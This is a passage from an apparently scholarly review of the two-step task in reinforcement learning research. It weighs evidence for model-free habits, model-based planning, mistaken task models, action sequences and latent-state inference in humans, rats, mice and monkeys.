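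Moran and colleagues used the next choice to test which object got the credit. When that choice was between the key and a phone that also opens the brown room, treasure in the brown room should not have affected a planner's choice, because it counts equally for both objects. Yet finding treasure there made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose the key, which suggests that they had credited the key directly, in a model-free way. In the corresponding test for the stove, which does not open the brown room, the effect was only about 9 points (p = 0.028 for the difference). Treasure in the green room also favoured the key over the stove (p = 0.048), although participants couldn't have known the ghost's choice when they found it.

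Those two results are close to the usual threshold of significance. The fitted learning rates are somewhat stronger evidence, with a higher rate for the object the ghost picked than for the one it rejected (p = 0.010). Moran and colleagues could reject equal learning about the two objects in only 12 of the 40 individuals. They suggest that people either wait to assign credit until the second room opens, or replay the trial later with the ghost's choice filled in. Like the latent-state strategy, this inference uses knowledge of the task to uncover something hidden, in this case the cause of a past outcome. The values it helps to train can still be entirely model-free.

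### Brain activity at the moment of choice

If people planned only at feedback or rest, they would not need to think of future states when they choose. In 2015, a group in New York looked for signs that people do think ahead when they choose. Twenty people in an fMRI scanner played a task that, like the spaceship task of Kool and colleagues, uses two starting pairs to detect planning. Each trial began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. In each pair, one option always led to pictures of body parts and the other to pictures of scenes. These two kinds of picture activate different regions of the visual system.

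On a quarter of the trials, grey boxes replaced the second-stage pictures, so any activity specific to body parts or scenes could not have come from seeing them. People whose choices were more model-based showed more activity for the kind of picture they had chosen to visit, relative to the other kind (p = 0.036). This relationship held when the analysis included only trials on which participants had chosen the same second-stage state as on the previous trial (p = 0.026). People with more of this activity also had weaker model-free prediction errors in the striatum (r = −0.73, p < 0.001).

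This is direct evidence, though from a small sample, that model-based choice is associated with thinking of the future state at about the time of the decision, and it counts against the idea that all the computation happens before the trial begins. However, fMRI is too slow to show whether people thought of the state before choosing or merely expected it afterwards, and volunteers in the study by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues expected the usual state even when their first choices showed no planning. The fMRI researchers also acknowledge that a stored predictive representation would fit their data, because a successor learner retrieves the future state from its table when it chooses.

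### When prediction happens and what it leaves to relearn

Classifying a strategy as "model-free" or "model-based" combines three separate questions: when the learner predicts, what it stores, and what it must relearn after a change. The table lists the answers for the pure form of each strategy.

| Strategy | When it predicts the next states | What it stores | What it must relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
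| Plain model-free | Never | A value for each action | Action values, after any change |
| Model-free with retrospective inference | Never; it infers past causes at feedback | A value for each action, and a model for assigning credit | Action values, after any change |
| Latent-state | Never | A belief about the good state, and a response for each belief | The responses, if the transitions change |
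| Successor representation | During earlier experience; it looks up the result when choosing | Expected future visits, and a reward for each state | The expected visits, if transitions or later choices change |
| Dyna | At feedback or rest | Action values and a model | Only what changed, given enough replay |
| Planner | At each choice | Single transitions and rewards | Only the transition or reward that changed |

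The ordinary two-step task varies only the rewards and leaves participants free to think between trials. To separate the last three strategies, an experimenter could change a distant link, as in transition revaluation, or restrict the time available for replay. Russek and colleagues also propose hampering planning at the moment of choice with time pressure or a distracting task.

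## Planners who look partly model-free

In the standard analysis, an effect of reward on the next first-stage choice counts as evidence of model-free learning, because a planner who understands the task should show almost no such effect. But the effect can also be large in a planner who misunderstands the task. The mixture of strategies that Daw and colleagues found in 2011 may therefore include some planning based on a mistaken model of the task.

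### Instructions with a story

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, at the University of Zurich, came to this idea by accident. Their informal account, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, explains that they had designed a two-step task to study how the presentation of the options affects habits. Rewards had negative effects on choice that neither strategy could explain, and after a series of analyses they decided that the participants must have misunderstood the task. They then rewrote the instructions as a story, as other researchers had done in a version for children.

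In the magic carpet version, participants took the role of musicians who travelled to one of two mountains to play the flute for genies. Each mountain had two genies, each in its own lamp. A genie in the mood for music came out and paid a gold coin, and its interest in music could change over time. The other version used spaceships. Both stories explained the rare transitions, but the transition and reward probabilities were the same as in the 2011 task. One version had 24 participants and the other had 21.

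*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) reports that people who received the detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. A poster on the same experiments, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare), compares the fitted weights with those from two earlier datasets.

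| Experiment | Median w | Middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues, 2011 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues, original design | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

In both story versions, the interaction between reward and transition was 5.9 times as large as in Kool and colleagues' data. Gijsen and colleagues later reanalysed the two story datasets and also found small effects of reward and strong interactions. However, nobody had randomly assigned people to the story or the usual instructions. Kool and colleagues recruited participants online and the 2011 volunteers played in a brain scanner, so the groups differed in more than their instructions.

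Both medians are also well below 1, so the hybrid model still attributes roughly a quarter of first-stage control to a model-free learner. Part of this shortfall may be statistical. If the fitting program keeps w between 0 and 1, estimation errors can only lower a pure planner's w. Feher da Silva and Hare proposed a second reason, that some participants were still planning with a wrong model.

### A planner that learns less from rare transitions

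To test whether planners could look partly model-free, Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with no model-free component on 1,000 trials each. Some had the correct model of the task. Others had a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones, as a person might if they thought rare transitions were accidents and paid little attention to what followed.

The effect on stay probabilities can be calculated with the settings of the earlier examples, in which each second-stage state has a single value that starts at 0.5, and β is 5. Suppose the planner chooses A, reaches *a* by a common transition and wins. The value of *a* rises to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The planner now prefers A by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16 and chooses it again with probability 0.69.

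Suppose A leads to *b* by a rare transition and the planner wins there. The value of *b* rises only to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The planner now prefers B, which leads to *b* more often, but only by 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.04. It repeats A with probability 0.45, whereas a planner that learned equally from common and rare transitions would repeat it with probability 0.38.

| Previous trial | Planner with a learning rate of 0.5 throughout | Planner with 0.8 after common and 0.2 after rare transitions |
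|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The first planner tends to stay after a reward on common trials and to switch after a reward on rare ones. These tendencies cancel exactly, so reward has no effect on average. In the second planner, the common trials have four times as much influence, so the tendencies no longer cancel. Averaged over the two transitions, this planner stays with probability 0.57 after a reward and 0.43 after a failure. Its reward index is 0.28 and its planning index is 0.48.

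A hybrid learner with α = 0.5, λ = 1, β = 6.2 and w = 0.81 would have the same four stay probabilities, so the first trial after equal starting values can't distinguish a learner that is one-fifth habitual from a planner that neglects rare transitions. The two differ over longer sequences, but when Feher da Silva and Hare fitted the standard hybrid model to their simulated planners, it still classified the ones with unequal learning rates as mixtures. A weight of 0.81 is close to the medians in the story versions, though this doesn't show that people used this model.

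The poster's other mistaken planner believes that one first-stage symbol is unlucky and halves the value of whatever comes after it. If the unlucky symbol is B, the planner's preference for A becomes

Q(A) − Q(B) = [0.7·V(a) + 0.3·V(b)] − 0.5·[0.3·V(a) + 0.7·V(b)] = 0.55·V(a) − 0.05·V(b)

Outcomes in *b* now hardly matter to the first choice. The outcomes that do matter follow common transitions when the planner has chosen A, so rewards tend to make it stay, and rare transitions when it has chosen B, so rewards tend to make it switch. Staying after rewards dominates because the planner picks A 78% of the time when both values start at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the reward index is about 0.12 and the planning index about 0.26. The hybrid fit classified these planners as mixtures too.

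### Did participants have wrong models?

The simulations show that mistaken planning could explain an effect of reward. To argue that it does in real people, Feher da Silva and Hare used a feature of the spaceship version, in which different first-stage displays could mean the same thing. A model-free learner that stores a separate value for each display should show an effect of reward mainly when the same display returns. But the effect was about as large when a different display with the same meaning appeared. A planner with a wrong model would carry the outcome over to the new display, because its model concerns where the ships go and not what the screen looks like.

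The argument depends on which situations the model-free learner treats as the same. If people translated every display into "the ship for the red planet", they could attach a habit to that description, and the habit would carry over between displays just as well. The finding therefore rules out habits tied to particular displays more firmly than it rules out habits in general.

In Kool and colleagues' data, reward had a smaller effect when the first-stage options had switched sides since the previous trial, even though the side of the screen doesn't affect where an option leads. Some participants may have believed that it did, but a habit of pressing a particular key would produce the same result.

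When Feher da Silva and Hare used the previous four trials to predict each choice in the story data, the observed effects also differed substantially from those that the fitted hybrid model generated. This is good evidence that the hybrid model is missing something, but it doesn't show that the missing part is a misunderstanding. One could probably devise a wrong model to explain almost any effect of reward, so the hypothesis that people plan with a wrong model is testable only once someone specifies that model.

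### People who received no instructions

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues fitted three planners with incorrect beliefs to the choices of their healthy volunteers, who had received no explanation of the task. All three fitted worse than the traditional model-free, model-based and mixed models in both the first and third sessions.

These volunteers had no instructions to misread, yet reward affected their choices from the start. Practice later strengthened the planning signature in the regression. The fitted strength of planning, however, hardly changed between the first and third sessions (an increase of 0.07, P = 0.65), probably because so few people had begun to plan. People with a stronger planning signature won more rewards over the three sessions (r = 0.41).

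The full study had 204 participants in Lisbon and New York: 109 healthy volunteers, 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 49 with mood and anxiety disorders. Practice alone led to less planning in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the later explanation helped all three groups about equally. So people with obsessive-compulsive disorder had more trouble discovering the task's structure, but used it just as successfully once they knew it. This can't fully explain the planning deficits that earlier studies found in the disorder, because participants in the two-step task usually receive instructions.

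Explaining the task's structure to people doesn't always help them plan. The researchers randomly assigned 42 of the healthy volunteers in Lisbon to a version in which the transition probabilities reversed from time to time. Most of them found it too complex, and the explanation did not noticeably promote planning.

The uninstructed results are the clearest case of behaviour that looks purely model-free, and they are evidence against the three wrong models that Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tried. They can't exclude every wrong model, because one such model makes exactly the same choices as a habit. A planner who has not realised that the second stage matters might believe that each first-stage action leads to a reward with some fixed or changing probability. The value it gives action A is then its estimate of the probability that A leads to a reward. If it corrects that estimate by a fixed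 fraction of the error after each trial, it stores and updates the same number as the model-free learner with λ = 1, so no sequence of choices could distinguish the two.

### Planning whole sequences of actions

A participant in the two-step task can also disregard the middle of the trial without being confused about it. They might choose a pair of key presses as a unit and carry out both without attending to the state in between, much as someone tying a shoelace does not decide on each movement separately. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed that such sequences account for the apparently model-free part of people's choices. On their view, a top-level planner chooses among single actions and ready-made sequences, and habits consist of carrying out the sequences.

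Fifteen people played 270 trials of their version. They made both choices with the same two keys, and the second choice was between the two keys of a slot machine. Each slot machine key paid out with probability 0.7 or 0.2. On each trial, every key's probability had a one in seven chance of being reset at random to one of those two values.

Suppose a participant presses the left key, arrives at the unexpected slot machine, then presses the right key and wins. A planner that considers one action at a time should now lean towards pressing right first, because that usually leads to the machine that paid. A planner that considers sequences learns that left-right was followed by money and becomes more likely to choose left-right again, so its first choice looks like a repeat of a rewarded action. Someone who sometimes chooses single actions and sometimes sequences will show both an effect of reward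 and the planning signature, as the participants did (coefficients of 0.61 and 0.41).

The hybrid model also predicts that pattern, so Dezfouli and Balleine examined the second choice. They selected trials on which participants reached a different slot machine from the one on the previous trial. A person repeating a rewarded sequence should press the same second key as last time, even though the machine has changed. A hybrid learner, or anyone who chose the first action on its own, has no reason to repeat that key press.

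Participants tended to repeat the second key press when the previous trial had been rewarded and they had repeated the first press (p < 0.008 for the interaction). Reward alone had no significant effect on the second press. It should have made participants more likely to repeat that press, whatever they had pressed first, if they had simply assumed that a key rewarded on one machine would be rewarded on the other. Simulations of the sequence model reproduced the observed pattern, but simulations of the hybrid did not. A formal comparison of model families also favoured the sequence models.

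This is good evidence that people use sequences in this version of the task, but weaker evidence that they do so in the original version, where the options swap sides at random. There, a fixed pair of key presses would select different options from trial to trial, so people would gain less from storing it. Dezfouli and Balleine concluded that model-free learning is unnecessary for explaining habitual actions, but did not claim to have excluded it.

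Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They noticed that planning with action sequences looks like model-free learning only if the person ignores the route to the reward. This is easy when every win ends with the same picture of money, because the planner then needs to remember only how often each sequence led to "money" or "no money".

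Morris and Cushman therefore replaced wins and failures with scores from −5 to 5. Tracking the probability of every score would require 11 end states and 44 probabilities, 11 for each of the four second-stage options. It is much simpler to treat each second-stage option as a separate state with a drifting value. A planner that does this updates the value of the state where it won. After a rare transition, the best way back to that state is a sequence that starts with the other first-stage action, so planning over sequences no longer produces an effect of reward on the first choice. Any such effect should come from model-free learning.

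In two experiments with modified tasks of this kind, people showed the model-free effect and clear evidence of choosing sequences. This supports both mechanisms at once, but only if people had adopted the simpler picture of the task. A participant who sorted the scores into "good" and "bad" would again be facing two end states, where sequences can look like habits.

### Evidence for a separate model-free process

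If misunderstanding were the main source of the effect of reward, good instructions should reliably remove it. A group at the Autonomous University of Madrid tried to confirm this in 2022 by repeating the magic carpet experiment with 59 students and a preregistered analysis. The students showed a weaker planning signature than participants in the original study (p = 0.02) and a lower fitted w (p = 0.002). The effect of reward did not differ significantly between the studies (p = 0.18). The students behaved like the mixed learners of earlier experiments.

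The Madrid group also gave participants a questionnaire about the task, and excluding everyone who made a mistake on it hardly changed the results, so gross misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. Participants could still have made a subtler mistake, since a planner that learns less from rare transitions could know which carpet usually flies to which mountain. But the replication undermines the claim that a good story is enough to make people plan almost exclusively. That claim had rested on two groups of about 20 people.

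Another 59 students got the same story with the options in fixed positions on the screen. The effect of reward was slightly larger in this group (one-tailed p = 0.039, or about 0.08 two-tailed), while w was practically the same. The Madrid researchers suggest that fixed positions let people connect a picture with a particular movement, as a habit requires. Fixed positions also make a stored sequence of key presses useful, so the result would fit Dezfouli and Balleine's account equally well.

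An experiment with fully predictable transitions avoids the question of how people interpret rare ones. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) used the design with two pairs of spaceships, in which planners apply what they learn on a planet from one pair to choices between the other. The 140 participants first practised until they knew which ship flew to which planet. Over the next 125 trials, the pair stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group and switched 80% of the time for the other. Applying knowledge across pairs is more useful when the pairs switch often. In simulations, agents with a higher model-based weight, w, earned slightly more reward under frequent switching (r = 0.17), but w made no significant difference under frequent repetition.

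Both groups then played another 125 trials with equal numbers of repetitions and alternations. The group used to alternation had a higher w in this phase (one-tailed p < 0.01, d = 0.4), although nobody had told either group about the frequencies. Held and colleagues conclude that people learn from experience how much planning a situation requires.

A constant misunderstanding of the task could not explain why w depended on the earlier trials, but one that changed with practice might. People who often switch between the pairs get more practice in treating two ships as equivalent, which may give them a more usable model of the task. Their experience would then have improved the model itself, as well as possibly changing how often they relied on it.

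In work published in 2023, Feher da Silva, Hare and others found that instructions that led to more correct model-based choices also reduced mental effort. This contradicts a simple trade-off between habit and planning, in which people plan only when the extra reward justifies the extra effort. It need not contradict the results of Held and colleagues, because the effort of planning may depend on how clearly a person understands the task.

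The same 2023 work challenged the brain evidence. Daw and colleagues had found both model-free and model-based prediction errors in the ventral striatum. The 2023 researchers argued that flaws in the earlier analyses had probably produced this result. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no sign of model-free prediction errors there. However, Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, found both kinds of learning signal in the striatum in a large brain-imaging sample. He also compared groups of people who used different strategies, and took their brain activity during choice as further evidence that model-free computation is widespread.

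A large sample makes it less likely that the mixed signal seen in 17 volunteers was due to chance. It helps less with the disagreement about analysis, because more data cannot correct a method that confuses two similar signals. The two kinds of prediction error are calculated from models of the same choices and rewards, and they often rise and fall together. A planner with a wrong model may also have values close enough to a mixture of the two to correlate with both.

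### People who plan elsewhere

Mistaken models and stored sequences can make planning in the two-step task look weaker than it is. People may also plan little in this task even though they can plan well in others. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Such damage often disrupts planning in daily life, such as organizing several errands.

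Thirty of these patients played the two-step task, as did 19 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people of similar age. No group showed much evidence of planning, and the groups did not differ in behaviour. These results alone could suggest that the damage had left planning intact, or that none of the participants could plan.

About two years later, Holton and colleagues tested 10 of the patients with ventromedial damage, eight patients with other damage and 30 healthy people on Four-in-a-Row, a board game in which two players try to line up four pieces on a four-by-nine grid. All but one of the 18 patients had also done the two-step task. Each participant played 40 games against computer opponents whose strength depended on the participant's results. The patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups.

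The researchers then fitted a model of the players' thinking that separates how far they look ahead from how well they judge a position. They ran each person's fitted model on 5,482 board positions to estimate the average length of the sequence of moves it searched. The patients with ventromedial damage did not look as far ahead and more often overlooked important features of the board. Like w, these estimates depend on the model, but the difference in playing strength was calculated only from wins, losses and draws.

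The patient groups that played the board game Four-in-a-Row were small, and the healthy participants were different people from those in the two-step task. Still, patients who had looked alike in the two-step task differed in their planning in the game. A weak planning signature in the two-step task is therefore poor evidence that a person cannot plan. Part of the reason may be that planning earns almost no more reward than habit in the original two-step design, whereas a player who fails to look ahead in Four-in-a-Row soon loses.

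## What trained rats, mice and monkeys do

Some people who can plan show little sign of it in the two-step task, whereas trained rats' choices look almost entirely planned in the best-known rat version. Such choices are harder to interpret in animals than in people. Experimenters can't explain the transitions to animals, which must learn the whole task by trial and error and get far more practice than human volunteers.

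The mice in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* trained for about three weeks and then did an average of 576 trials a day. The main dataset has 230,237 trials from 17 mice. That is about 13,500 per mouse, 67 times as many as a human volunteer did in 2011, and more than enough time to form the habits that Akam and colleagues simulated. Their reward-as-cue learner needed far more trials than one human session provides before its values moved even halfway to their targets, but at the mice's pace it would reach that point in three days.

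Animal versions also tend to use high-contrast rewards like those of the reduced task, which make extended-state strategies worthwhile as well as planning.

### Rats that look like planners

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, trained rats on a task very close to the reduced task. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, a later study that used the same task, describes the procedure. The rat pokes its nose into a central port to start a trial, then into one of two choice ports. A sound indicates which of two outcome ports it has reached, and that port may give water. The transition and reward probabilities are those of the reduced task, except that the rewards swap at unpredictable moments. Each rat's transition probabilities never change.

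The researchers used a regression on earlier trials to estimate how much each combination of transition and outcome made the rat repeat its choice. They also fitted a mixture model that combines a planner with simpler tendencies to repeat the last choice, react to novelty and favour one side. They could remove a component or add another, such as a model-free learner, and check how the fit changed. The planner had the most influence on the rats' choices, and the rats showed little or no sign of the model-free learning that accompanies planning in people.

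Miller and colleagues then infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the dorsal hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. This weakened the planning pattern. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had a similar effect.

These results exclude a plain model-free learner, because a regression that includes earlier trials largely accounts for the starting values that can create a false interaction. The regression also tests for the reward-as-cue strategy, but it can't exclude latent-state inference or a successor representation.

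The drug experiment doesn't remove this ambiguity. A latent-state learner has to remember where recent rewards came from, and a rat without a working hippocampus might lose that memory. Earlier lesion experiments give this possibility some support, because hippocampal damage had negligible effects on outcome devaluation in lever-pressing rats. If the hippocampus were necessary for every kind of planning, those rats should have failed the devaluation test.

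It is also unclear why the rats showed so little model-free learning. The review *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports the researchers' suggestion that the rats had trained more than people do, and proposes adjusting the hours of training until the two species behave alike. But long training also gives an animal the chance to replace planning with a stored response, so matching the fitted weights would not guarantee matching strategies. Not all rats show this pattern, either. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, found a mixture of model-based and model-free choices in their own version of the task.

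### Reversing the transitions

In a 2021 mouse study, Akam and a larger team changed the task so that fixed responses would not work. A mouse first chooses between a top and a bottom port, and this choice leads to a left or a right port that may give water. The reward probabilities are 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other, or 0.4 on both. This resembles the rat task, but from time to time the transitions reverse, so that if the top port usually led to the left, it now usually leads to the right.

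A rule such as "after a reward on the left, choose top" is correct under one arrangement of the transitions and wrong under the other. If the transitions are reversed half the time, the reward-as-cue learner's values for the two actions average about 0.50 each, so it favors neither.

The strategy still fails if the cue also includes the mouse's last choice. Suppose a mouse with no other information chooses top, arrives on the right and gets water. There is an 80% chance that the right side is the good one, and an 80% chance that top usually leads there. Choosing top again is correct if both statements are true or both are false, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The probability is the same if the rewarded trial ended on the left. The best rule based on one trial is therefore to repeat a rewarded choice and abandon an unrewarded one, which looks like ordinary model-free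 learning.

A more complex latent-state learner could still solve the task by tracking two hidden facts, which side is good and which way the transitions currently run, and storing a response for each combination.

| Good side | Top usually leads to | Stored response |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Top |
| Left | Right | Bottom |
| Right | Left | Bottom |
| Right | Right | Top |

Let *p* be its belief that left is good and *q* its belief that top usually leads left. It should choose top when *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is above one half. A planner with the same beliefs would calculate

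Q(top) − Q(bottom) = 0.36·(2p − 1)·(2q − 1)

which is positive under exactly the same condition. Reversals therefore defeat a fixed link from reward location to action, but they can't defeat a fixed link from a richer belief to action. They do make the habit harder to acquire, since the animal has to discover two hidden variables and four responses instead of one variable and two responses.

### What the mice did

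The mice chose the better port on 68% of trials by the end of a block. They adjusted somewhat faster after a reversal of the transitions (a time constant of 17.6 trials) than after a reversal of the rewards (22.7 trials, p = 0.009). Both adjustments were slow compared with a simpler task, where mice chose directly between two ports that gave water and the time constant was 3.57 trials. A learner that tracked both hidden facts efficiently would need far fewer than 20 trials, so the mice probably didn't track both, or did so poorly.

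They were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward and after a common transition (p < 0.001 for each), but the interaction between the two, which is the usual sign of planning, was not significant (p = 0.79). They may still have been planning, because planning predicts a different pattern when the transitions can reverse. A planner that picks top in order to reach the left port becomes more confident in that choice when it arrives there, whether or not it is rewarded. With *p* and *q* both at 0.8, it estimates a 68% chance that top is correct. A common transition raises this to 76%, and a rare one lowers it to 50%.

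Simulations confirmed that a planner fitted to the mice's choices would show strong effects of both reward and transition and a smaller interaction, while a fitted model-free learner would show a strong effect of reward and little else. The mice showed an effect of transition, like the planner, but no interaction, like the model-free learner. The best-fitting model combined the two strategies and added forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices, which built up over many trials, and habits tied to particular movements.

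Mice also reached the second port faster after a common transition, which some researchers have taken as evidence of planning. But each second-stage state in this apparatus always requires the same movement, so a mouse could learn to prepare a left turn after poking the top port without using its expectation of the left port to choose where to poke first.

The most informative behavioural result came from mice that did the task without transition reversals. They adapted to reward reversals much faster than mice that did the version with transition reversals, showed no overall effect of reward and had a strong interaction between reward and transition, as a nearly pure planner would. A planner should handle changes in rewards and transitions about equally well, so planning alone does not readily explain why behaviour differed so much between the two versions.

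The researchers offer three explanations. The mice may plan in both versions but rely on planning much more when the transitions are fixed. They may use latent-state inference with fixed responses when the transitions allow it. Or they may use a successor representation. The researchers argue that a successor representation could not solve the version with reversals, but in a task this short its table can relearn a reversal as fast as a planner can. Latent-state inference explains the contrast most directly, since reversals remove the regularity it needs. If that is right, the strong planning signature in animals with fixed transitions, including Miller's rats, may come in large part from fixed responses.

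### Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex

In the same study, the researchers looked for planning in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobe, first by recording its neurons with a miniature microscope. Shortly before and around the choice, the neurons' activity carried information about the current transition probabilities and the side the chosen port was likely to lead to. After the transition, it reflected whether the mouse had reached the expected side. Information about the current reward probabilities did not build up before the choice in the same way, so the activity probably did not just represent a belief about where the water was. However, the analysis of transitions used only five sessions from three mice.

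To test whether the region mattered for choice, the researchers gave 11 mice a light-sensitive protein that let them switch off the region's neurons. On one trial in six, they switched the neurons off from the moment the mouse learned the outcome until its next choice. Twelve control mice received the light without the protein.

| Effect on the next choice | Change when the region was silenced |
|---|---|
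| Common or rare transition | Reduced (p = 0.007) |
| Reward or no reward | None detected (p = 0.94) |
| Interaction of transition and reward | None detected (p = 0.90) |

Silencing therefore impaired the mice's use of the last transition but not their tendency to repeat rewarded choices. The impairment was larger in mice with a stronger fitted model-based component (r = −0.91). In the simpler task with two water ports, where the animal has no transitions to track, silencing had a very small effect.

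This is strong evidence that the two influences depend on partly separate mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that the mice looked ahead, because the latent-state learner with four stored responses also uses each transition to update *q*, and its choices would show the same loss if silencing disrupted that update. The correlation with the fitted component doesn't distinguish planning from latent-state learning, since under either strategy silencing would have a larger effect on a mouse that relied heavily on transitions. The light stayed on from outcome to choice, so the mice could have lost either the record of the last transition or the ability to use that record in evaluating the next choice.

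### Rewards that change beliefs

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, returned to fixed transitions and used neural evidence to address the narrower question of whether mice treated the two second-stage states as linked. Eighteen mice chose between a left and a right port, each of which usually led to a different reward port, upper or lower. When one reward port gave a reward with probability 0.8, the other did so with probability 0.2. In neutral blocks, both probabilities were 0.5.

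The mice showed a clear planning signature that lasted over several trials. The transition strongly affected whether they repeated their choice after a reward, but hardly mattered after a failure. Neither the standard planner nor the standard latent-state learner behaves this way, so Blanco-Pozo and colleagues adapted both. They let the planner learn at different rates from outcomes that were better than expected and outcomes that were worse, and they made the latent-state learner treat every failure as the same event, wherever it happened. Both adapted models reproduced the choices closely. Even with more than 180,000 trials, neither comparing the models nor combining them in one model could establish which strategy the mice were using.

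But the models disagree about what a reward does to the state where it did not occur. Starting from even values, a reward at the upper port has these effects under the standard version of each strategy:

| Learner | Value of the upper port | Value of the lower port |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that learns about each state separately (α = 0.5) | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Latent-state learner | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.32 |

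To measure these values, the researchers recorded from dopamine neurons and from two regions that receive their signals. Dopamine activity rises when events turn out better than expected, so its response on arrival at a port indicates how good the animal thinks the port is. The response was lower when the previous trial had ended with a reward at the other port than when it had ended there without one. A reward at one port had evidently lowered the value the mice gave the other. Forgetting can't explain this, because it would lower an unvisited port's value whether or not the visited one gave a reward.

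Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then tested whether the dopamine response at the outcome causes the change in choice. In seven mice, they stimulated dopamine neurons with light on a quarter of the trials. Stimulation just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it (p = 0.008). Stimulation at the outcome had no detectable effect on the next choice, although natural rewards produce a very large dopamine response then. If the stimulation had worked like a reward, the mice would have been more likely to repeat their first choice after a common transition and to switch after a rare one. The data favoured no effect over a reward-like effect by about 20 to 1.

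In another seven mice, inhibiting the neurons at the outcome also left choices unchanged, with odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of no effect. Both manipulations were strong enough to change behaviour in separate tests. Mice poked a port repeatedly to receive the stimulation, and inhibition made them less likely to repeat an action.

A reward therefore seems to influence the next choice by giving information about the state of the task. At least in well-trained mice, this does not require the dopamine signal that accompanies the reward. That result counts equally against a plain model-free learner whose values depend on dopamine and a planner that uses dopamine to update the values of the second-stage states. It is compatible with a planner that gets those values from a belief about which port is good.

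Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also built a neural network that reproduces these results without looking ahead. One part, representing the cortex, learns to predict the next observation and so learns to track which port is good. Another part, representing the basal ganglia, learns by reinforcement which action to take given that information. With its connections frozen after training, the network showed a strong planning signature, and a reward at one port lowered the value of the other. The network uses its predictions of the next observation only to train the first part, and it makes them after selecting an action. This shows that a brain could predict future states accurately and still choose its actions by a learned response.

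### Recordings from monkeys

Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex and striatum*, recorded single neurons in the anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys, and in the caudate and putamen, which are parts of the striatum. The monkeys did a version of the two-step task with fixed transitions and a choice at the second stage. Each second-stage option gave a high, medium or low reward, and stayed at that level for five to nine trials before it could change.

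In all four regions, some neurons tracked the planner's values but not the model-free ones. The share was 30% in the anterior cingulate cortex and 19% to 24% in the other three, compared with 10% expected by chance. Value signals in the caudate changed after rare transitions. The anterior cingulate encoded transitions most strongly, which agrees with the mouse results.

The journal published the reviews with the researchers' replies. One reviewer questioned a finding that neurons responded to a common transition much as they did to a high reward. A monkey that chooses well usually aims for the better state, so a common transition tends to make reward more likely, and the similarity might follow from the design. Miranda and colleagues agreed that expected reward could explain it. They reworded the claim and used a stricter statistical test, in which the correlation remained significant. Another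 reviewer objected to the statement that caudate activity represented the value of the monkey's current state, and the researchers replaced it with a more modest one.

The second reviewer also pointed out that recordings can't show whether the activity drives behaviour, and that the monkeys had trained extensively beforehand. The researchers replied that their earlier analysis of the same animals had found a stable mixture of strategies, mostly planning, over weeks of testing. But a stable mixture does not rule out latent-state inference, and Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that training may have led the monkeys to use latent states. Because rewards stayed at the same level for several trials, where the last high reward had been was a good cue to the next choice in this version too.

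### Separating a stored response from a look ahead

Neural activity that reflects the current state, the better state or the value of a state is compatible with both planning and model-free strategies. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues could distinguish between two specific models because they measured something for which the models made different predictions. But their result concerns how the mice learned about rewards, and a planner that infers which port is good would also lower its estimate of the unvisited port's value.

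Such a planner differs from the latent-state learner only when the transitions change and the animal has not yet had a chance to learn new responses. For example, a mouse might have trained with fixed transitions and currently believe the upper port is good. The experimenter then reverses the transitions for the first time and shows the mouse the new arrangement on forced trials, where only one choice port is available. Each forced trial ends as soon as the upper or lower port lights up, before any outcome.

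| Learner | After a reward at one port, the value of the other | First free choice after the forced trials |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that learns about each state separately | Stays the same | Switches |
| Planner that infers which state is good | Falls | Switches |
| Latent-state learner with stored responses | Falls | Stays with the old response |

A successor learner would switch too, because the forced trials would update its table. The experiment would therefore distinguish learners that store a response from those that use a prediction, whether they compute it at the moment of choice or look it up. Recordings could show whether neural activity before the choice reflects the new destination of each port, and briefly silencing neurons in that interval could show whether the choice depends on that activity.

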